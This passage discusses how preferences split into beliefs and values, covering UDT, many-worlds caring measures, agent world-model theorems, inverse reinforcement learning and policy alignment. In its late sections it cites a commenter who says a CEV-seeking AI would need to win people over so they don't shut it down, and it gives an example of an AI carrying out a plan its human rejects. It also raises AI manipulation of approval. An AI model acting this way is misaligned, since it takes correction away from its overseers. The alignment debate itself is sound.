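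The umbrella calculation multiplies a weight by a utility in each world and adds the results, so it needs Independence as much as ordinary expected utility does. Wei Dai made this point when he introduced UDT. If your preferences about the programs satisfy Independence, you can represent them with a probability distribution over programs and a utility function for each. Otherwise, you need a utility function on the whole list. In the three-box case, it makes no sense to ask how much the agent cares about the heads world by itself, because the value of an apple there depends on the fruit in the tails world.

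The caring view therefore offers an answer to one of Wei Dai's 2009 questions, what the probabilities in the representation stand for, but it doesn't explain why preferences have the structure that makes the representation possible. It arguably makes that structure harder to explain, because his intuitive case for Independence relied on only one possible world being actual, and the caring view treats all possible worlds as real. He had already given up Independence in the case of the two copies who need a vaccine, where both copies were real.

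Philosophers of physics have had much the same argument. In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. The Born rule, which physicists use to predict results, gives every branch a weight. The philosopher Hilary Greaves suggested that this weight is a "caring measure" of how much a rational agent should care about what happens in the branch. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, preferred this proposal to saying that the agent is uncertain which branch she will find herself in, but denied that rationality requires anyone to maximise a weighted sum over branches.

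Price argued that if all the branches are real, people can have preferences about the whole pattern across them. He compared this to leaving money to seven children. A parent can give each child $1,000, or give six of them $1,100 and the seventh $1,000. Nobody is worse off under the unequal plan, but many parents would think it worse because it is unjust. With two children, such a parent wants the second to have $1,100 if the first has $1,100, and $1,000 if the first has $1,000. The same preference applied to worlds instead of children is the preference for matching fruit, which violates Independence.

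Price also asked why a low weight should make someone's suffering matter less. When you accept a small risk in an operation, you largely ignore the version of you for whom it goes wrong, because you are confident he won't exist. In the many-worlds case he does exist, and his pain is "real pain, despite its weight". Greaves had replied to the comparison with the children by saying that the people in the branches are all the agent herself, which makes the choice more like taking a risk than dividing an inheritance. Price answered that decision theory doesn't depend on who benefits, since you can bet on a child's future happiness as easily as on your own.

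Greaves can base her weights on a quantity in physics. Wei Dai's weights have no such basis, but he doesn't claim that rationality dictates them, so he could accept Price's conclusion that the decision rule is a matter of preference. He would then have to accept that someone who rejects a weighted sum because they want fairness between worlds isn't making a mistake.

### Creationists and wishful thinkers

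A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* argued that God exists in some possible worlds, so on the caring view a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Wei Dai agreed that rationality doesn't choose the initial weights. He considered choosing them a problem for moral philosophy, as finding the right utility function already is. He thought arguments can still bear on such choices, though more weakly than on questions of rationality. Once you have your weights and utilities, however, only some beliefs and decisions serve them.

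On the caring view, a creationist is still wrong if she misjudges what fossils imply given her own prior. If she and the atheist both reason perfectly from different priors, they may still disagree, but that can happen on any subjective account of probability. The difference is that on the caring view, the facts would not show one of them to be right about which kind of world is real, because both kinds are real.

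The commenter then asked why anyone should keep the scientist's preference for simple worlds, where terrible things can happen to you, rather than adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours worlds where everything turns out the way you want. Wei Dai replied that people presumably care about the other worlds as well. He said they don't rewrite their utility functions to make everything infinitely good, and for the same reason they don't rewrite their priors. He also asked whether you would put all your money into lottery tickets if someone gave you a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real. If you would carry on much as before, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds.

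The commenter thought this was a good point, but it proves less than it seems to, because carrying on as before also fits the ordinary view that there is one real world and it is probably simple.

Nesov made a stronger case against wishful priors in 2022. He said that a given preference leaves no freedom to use a probability that disagrees with it. Suppose the woman with the umbrella would like a dry day and so cuts her probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.01. Going without the umbrella now scores 9.9 and carrying it scores 7.98, so she leaves it at home. By her original preferences, she has chosen an option worth 7.0 over one worth 7.4. She may change her numbers only in ways that keep her ranking, as a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation does. This argument rules out switching to a wishful prior for convenience, but it doesn't count against someone whose preferences matched such a prior from the start.

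Another of the commenter's objections is harder to answer. If you wish for $1,000 to appear in your bank account, you experience failure. The caring view can explain the memory of failure. Versions of you in worlds where wishes work remember success, and what you do after remembering failure has no effect on their worlds. But in some worlds wishes have always failed and will start working tomorrow, and your memories fit those worlds too. Someone who believes in a single real world also has to explain why she expects the future to resemble the past, which is the problem of induction, but she can at least say that there is a fact about what will happen to her. The caring view gives an odder account of expectation, in which some of the people with your memories will get the money and you plan for failure because you care more about the ones who won't.

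### Which worlds to care about

By early 2014, Scott Garrabrant had proposed, in a post called *Preferences without Existence*, caring about worlds in proportion to the simplicity of their mathematical laws. This gives roughly the same results as the prior based on program length, but the weights now express what he values, and no world has to be more real than another. The choice of machine for measuring simplicity is still arbitrary, but it is now a choice of values.

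Matolcsi agrees that the weights are a matter of values. He first tried to define probabilities by bets, but found that this definition also depended on values. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Under the betting definition, her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent between the two options.

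If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, betting on heads is worth 1/2 and betting on the number is worth ½p + ½(2p) = 1.5p. They are equal when p is 1/3. But she may think that having the same experience twice and forgetting it is no better than having it once. Then only the chance of at least one chocolate matters, and she is indifferent when

½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½.

This simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0, so p is about 0.382. Matolcsi still uses probabilities for everyday questions such as whether it will rain, but for questions like whether we live in a simulation, he asks what decision depends on the answer.

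*An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026) proposes a replacement, "Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care". You divide your concern among many distributions over worlds and moments, and the value you can get from each is limited by its share. Suppose you give 2% of your concern to a distribution that covers all of space and time, with later moments counting slightly less. Filling the universe with joy would be worth the full 2%, and it would still be worth 2% if you learned that there were a hundred times as many stars. An action that raised the joyful fraction of the universe from 0.002 to 0.003 throughout space and time would add 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. The limit stops a tiny chance of an infinite reward from determining all your choices.

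Matolcsi gives simplicity only about 0.1% of his concern. He likes simple mathematics, but he doesn't see why it should matter more than how dramatic, beautiful or good a world is. He also thinks it is cheating to choose a simplicity prior after seeing how well physics works. And if moments count for more when they are easy to describe, a civilisation could make itself more important by building the largest golden obelisk in the universe, because "the people beside the largest obelisk" is a short description. Matolcsi refuses to care about such tricks. He can refuse because he no longer needs a formula, but without one his theory barely constrains what he may decide to care about.

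Even so, he behaves quite normally. The world around him looks lawful and has no dragons in it, so he could affect the most dramatic worlds only if some strange story were true, such as a deity in one of them recruiting helpers from duller places. He gives such stories 0.1% as well, and cuts this to a quarter because they are contrived. His influence through them is then 99.9% × 0.1% × ¼, or about 0.025%. His direct influence through simple worlds is 0.1%, so the strange stories account for a fifth of the total. He reduces this fifth to about 1% after allowing for his unusually important place in history and for how little he knows about what such a deity would want.

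He admits the numbers are more or less made up, and the result is sensitive to them. If he gave the strange stories 10% instead of 0.1%, they would account for about 96% of his influence before the last two adjustments. He assigns about one ten-thousandth of his influence to acting as if an existing religion were true. He says other people might assign more because their values really are different, and he is wary of calling them crazy. In 2009, the commenter who brought up the creationist had treated much the same conclusion as a reason to reject the caring view.

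## The view that the split is real, and the test case of an AI serving a human

In the comments under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai tentatively answered his own second question, why people use a probability function and a utility function when two probability functions would do. He suggested that it saves work, because new information changes both of Nesov's functions, but someone with a probability function and a utility function has to do only "half of the Bayesian updating".

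If the man choosing between the coast and home learns that it will be sunny, the probability of each sunny world rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With Nesov's pair, he must also raise q from 0.4 to 0.8 for the sunny day at the coast and from 0.1 to 0.2 for the sunny day at home. The utilities of those two days, 1.6 and 0.4, stay the same.

This explains why a mind might keep one set of numbers that changes with evidence and another that doesn't, but not why people have their particular probabilities. After a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, the new probabilities update by the same rule and the new utilities of worlds also stay fixed, so the explanation fits them equally well. To explain people's particular probabilities, Wei Dai suggested that evolution favoured people who shared a prior as far as possible and differed mainly in their utilities, because this would make it easier to share information.

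Suppose two hunters both start with a probability of 0.2 that a river is safe to cross. One scouts it and raises his probability to 0.9. If the other trusts him, she can adopt his 0.9 without hearing what he saw. If her prior had been 0.5, the same evidence would have taken her to about 0.97, and she would need to know his prior to work that out. The advantage of a shared prior is clear enough, but Wei Dai offered no evidence that evolution worked this way.

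Another commenter argued that beliefs are easier to use in inference and planning if they are kept separate from values. The woman with the umbrella can reuse her 0.3 probability of rain when she hangs out the washing or plans a picnic. If she had stored only a tendency to take umbrellas, she would have to start from scratch each time. The commenter thought that sea slugs and robot vacuum cleaners lack the separation because it isn't worth the extra complexity.

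A third argument was that beliefs respond to evidence, while an organism's basic values should stay fixed, since almost any change to them would be bad by its present values. Nesov's objection to identifying beliefs with the prior applies here too. In expected utility theory, the prior is as fixed as the utility function, and only the agent's state of knowledge changes, meaning the event it conditions on. This state of knowledge doesn't depend on the representation, since the man who hears about the sun conditions both p and q on the same event.

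Nesov also had a more practical explanation for the split, which is that people calculate with the part of their preferences they can describe completely and leave the rest to judgement. If he is right, "utility" is partly a name for whatever nobody yet knows how to calculate. For example, a surgeon can calculate the risk of a complication and let the patient decide whether the operation is worth it.

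### Do minds really divide this way?

SilasBarta, who doubted that people separate beliefs from values precisely, gave an example from politics. Someone might think that global warming is unlikely to cause serious problems and still want high taxes on carbon dioxide as insurance. The position is consistent, but he expected its holder to have trouble explaining it, because listeners judge a statement by which side it seems to support. He accepted that people can separate beliefs from values when someone points out the difference.

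Another commenter looked for the split in the simplest stable system he could think of, a weight on a spring with a damper. The force in the spring is the nearest thing this system has to a belief, because it carries information about where the weight is. The same force is also the nearest thing it has to a value, because it returns the weight to its resting point. The commenter asked at what point between a spring and a human being beliefs and values become separate.

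A thermostat with a dial suggests that the split can be real, because you can change its target without touching its thermometer and replace a faulty thermometer without changing the target. This separation is very modest, but it is built into the device. Being able to describe something with a utility function is much weaker evidence of a split. One participant in the thread claimed that any computable agent can be modelled as maximising utility. Another replied that this is trivial, since you can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

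The thread's hardest case was a dog that barks, gets poked with a hot poker, and barks less afterwards. One side said the dog now values barking less. The other said it values freedom from pain as much as ever but has learned that barking leads to pain. SilasBarta thought both descriptions were too elaborate, because the connections that trigger barking may simply have weakened. There is nothing in a weaker connection to separate "barking brings pain" from "barking is less good".

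Further observation could help here, for example if the dog sees other dogs bark unharmed. If it has a separate belief about the poker, it may start barking again straight away. If its urge to bark has only weakened, it will probably need to relearn the habit. So the split may be real in some minds and absent in others, or real for only some of one animal's behaviour.

### What a capable agent's behaviour reveals

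In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that is good at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. In their setting, the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

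Their method resembles finding out someone's probabilities by offering her bets. Suppose you want to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. You give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have it open more than 30 times. A competent agent raises the arm that goes with the more likely result. If you repeat this with other numbers in place of 30, the agent switches arms at a number close to the door's true rate.

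If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Richens and colleagues also tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

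*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole state. The extension covers even an agent whose observations give it no information. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. The agent can act at random after its first move, and only that first choice depends on knowing the probabilities.

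These theorems support the commenter who said that value-free beliefs are worth having because they can be reused. An agent that can serve many goals must carry the same information about the world into all of them. But the theorems show only that the agent's behaviour contains this information. Richens and colleagues make no claim about whether the agent stores it separately or uses it to plan. The theorems also recover the real probabilities, which a competent agent has to respect, rather than the agent's own opinions. Recovering those opinions would require assuming instead that the agent does well according to its own model.

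Wei Dai asked about an agent with one set of preferences. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it takes the agent's goals as given and requires several of them. Richens and colleagues also proved that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, its behaviour puts no useful limits on the probabilities, even when it is optimal for every such goal.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much you can learn about an environment from an agent with one fixed reward function. If you initially know nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, seeing the optimal policy gives you exactly n log m bits of information about it, which is also the number of bits needed to write down the policy. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, while a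 full description of the environment takes 1,900 separate probabilities. The calculation assumes that you know what the agent is rewarded for, which is the other half of what Wei Dai wanted to separate.

Seeing inside an agent makes it easier to recover its model of the world. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) starts from the agent's estimates of how good each action is, instead of from the actions themselves. In a maze where reaching the exit is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies this by 0.9, a value of 0.729 means that the exit is three steps away. When nothing in the environment is random, one typical goal is enough to recover the whole model. Otherwise the goals have to span all the states. According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), the agent also has to be competent across the goals, because otherwise one can construct a wrong model of the world that fits its behaviour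 equally well.

People probably fall somewhere in between. They pursue many small goals, so it is usually easy to tell that someone knows where the station is, but much harder to tell what she believes about an untried plan that she has only one reason to care about.

### Correcting beliefs while respecting values

CEV would have to make this separation for the whole of humanity, since it corrects people's beliefs and respects their values. In the 2009 thread, Nesov said that the choice of representation wasn't very interesting because it doesn't affect behaviour. Wei Dai answered that it matters for CEV, and that if it shouldn't, this seems to be an argument against CEV. Nesov replied only that he had meant the alternative representations in his own earlier post. Another commenter accepted Wei Dai's conclusion and said that an AI looking for humanity's CEV would also have to be a politician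 and win over people with ordinary biases so that they didn't shut it down.

A small example shows what is at stake. A woman rejects a plan, and doing nothing scores 0. She may think that the plan has a 0.2 chance of working, with a utility of +10 if it works and −10 if it fails. Or she may give it a 0.5 chance, with utilities of +4 and −16. Her total is −6 either way. The two descriptions are related by a Jeffrey-Bolker rotation, so her preferences between the events in the example can't tell you which is right. Now an AI that puts the chance at 0.7 keeps her utilities and replaces her probability with its own:

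| Her probability that it works | Utility if it works | Utility if it fails | Her total | The AI's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +10 | −10 | −6 | +4 |
| 0.5 | +4 | −16 | −6 | −2 |

The AI carries out the plan under the first description, where it needs a probability above 0.5 to act, and refrains under the second, where it needs a probability above 0.8.

The problem disappears if the AI adds evidence to her beliefs instead of replacing them. Suppose it has evidence that is 28/3 (about 9.3) times as likely if the plan will work as if it will fail, and that this evidence doesn't matter to her in itself. Updating on it raises her probability of success from 0.2 to 0.7 under the first description and from 0.5 to about 0.90 under the second. The plan is then worth +4 and about +2.1 respectively, so the AI acts in both cases. Under either description, the plan has positive expected value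 whenever the evidence favours success by more than four to one.

Nesov's distinction between the prior and the state of knowledge therefore greatly weakens Wei Dai's dilemma. An AI can tell people things they don't know without first deciding which part of their preferences is belief. It needs the right split between beliefs and values only if it also tries to correct their priors. CEV might well have to do that, since people can weigh evidence badly as well as lack it.

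### Learning beliefs and values from behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, gave an early reason to doubt that an AI could find the right split by watching what people do. It showed that one can attribute any values to people by assuming the right kind of irrationality, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. For example, someone who takes an umbrella may want to stay dry and be choosing well, or may want to get wet and be choosing extremely badly.

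Even if a person is perfectly rational, her behaviour doesn't determine both her beliefs and her rewards without further assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer what people want from a series of choices. With 20 states and 5 actions, a complete record of how often she chooses each action in each state supplies 80 independent numbers. By Rawat and Rust's count, describing her beliefs, her rewards and the rate at which she discounts the future takes 2,081.

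Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming either the beliefs or the rewards and solving for the other. Many economists assume that people's beliefs match the facts, though they also have to assume something about the rewards, such as the value of one option in each state. Others assume the rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could then infer how each player thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. This works well for tennis because everyone knows what counts as winning.

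A wrong assumption may not show up until circumstances change. Rawat and Rust explain that different reward functions can fit someone's behaviour equally well in one environment but predict different behaviour in another where the probabilities differ. The AI with the plan has the same problem, because it takes utilities that fitted the woman's choices at her probability and uses them at 0.7. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs if the model leaves something out. For example, a driver who avoids a bridge because he wrongly thinks it is closed will appear to dislike bridges.

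Similar mistakes can occur when developers train AI models on people's ratings of their behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) includes a study in which priming people with different beliefs about what an agent could do changed their stated preferences. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes working out what the rater thinks the AI did and treating her rating as a judgment of that. If she approves because she thinks a robot is holding a ball, when its hand is only in front of the ball, her rating counts as approval of holding it. This should make ratings more informative, but someone still has to find out what she believed, and the work on this so far is theoretical.

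### Policy alignment

In *Policy Alignment* (2018), Abram Demski suggested avoiding the separation by having an AI do whatever the human would want it to do, judged by the human's probabilities and utilities together. A Jeffrey-Bolker rotation doesn't change what the human would want. In the example, the plan scores −6 under both descriptions, so the AI doesn't carry it out. Demski contrasted this with value learning, in which an AI learns a person's utilities and pursues them using its own beliefs. His main example was similar, with a plan that looks good to the AI and terrible to the humans, and no time to find out who is right.

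A commenter objected that if an AI knows the winning lottery numbers, it should buy him a ticket, even if he doesn't know that it knows and would rather it didn't buy one. Demski replied that this depends on how much the commenter trusts the AI about lotteries. The commenter can use his own probabilities to judge the policy of buying a ticket whenever the AI is sure of the numbers. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and the prize is $1 million. If he thinks the AI is right once in a thousand times when it is sure, the policy is worth about $1,000 a ticket, and he will want the AI to follow it. He won't want that if he thinks the AI's certainty is no evidence that its numbers are right. Demski saw no sense in building an AI to act in ways that people have good reason to consider unreliable.

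This is a good answer to what people should build, but the man still loses a fortune if the AI really does know the numbers and he is wrong to distrust it. The commenter said he would be happy with an AI that had the true utility function and perfectly accurate beliefs, whether or not it could explain itself. Demski argued that people would have no reason to trust such an AI and might reasonably want to shut it down.

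Others worried that the AI would be no cleverer than the person it served. Demski thought it could still search through far more plans than she could, and use any method of prediction she trusted more than herself. The first commenter thought it would be dangerous for the AI to rely on explaining its plans to win approval, because it would then be aligned with something it could manipulate. Another suggested a compromise: the AI would use its own beliefs but ask for clarification when the result differed too much from what policy alignment recommends. In the plan example, it would ask under the first description, but asking doesn't help when there isn't time.

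Policy alignment still leaves the AI with an inference problem, because it has to estimate the human's probabilities and utilities, even if it needn't tell them apart. Demski admitted that human beliefs are probably incoherent, so the AI would have to decide which beliefs are mistakes, and that brings back the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found.

Wei Dai, who suggested the name "policy alignment", was surprised that Demski had left out the question of what probabilities are, which seemed to him the most important consideration. If they measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, he would want the AI to use its greater intellect to find the correct prior. If they measure how much he cares about each world, he might want the AI to learn and use his own prior. He was also so unsure what his prior should be that he doubted an AI should adopt any of it uncritically.

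Demski replied that a person who is this unsure expects to change her mind when she hears good philosophical arguments. An AI judging its actions by her probabilities would take that into account, and might work hard to find such arguments for her. But he didn't know whether anyone's present probabilities contain something worth locking in forever.
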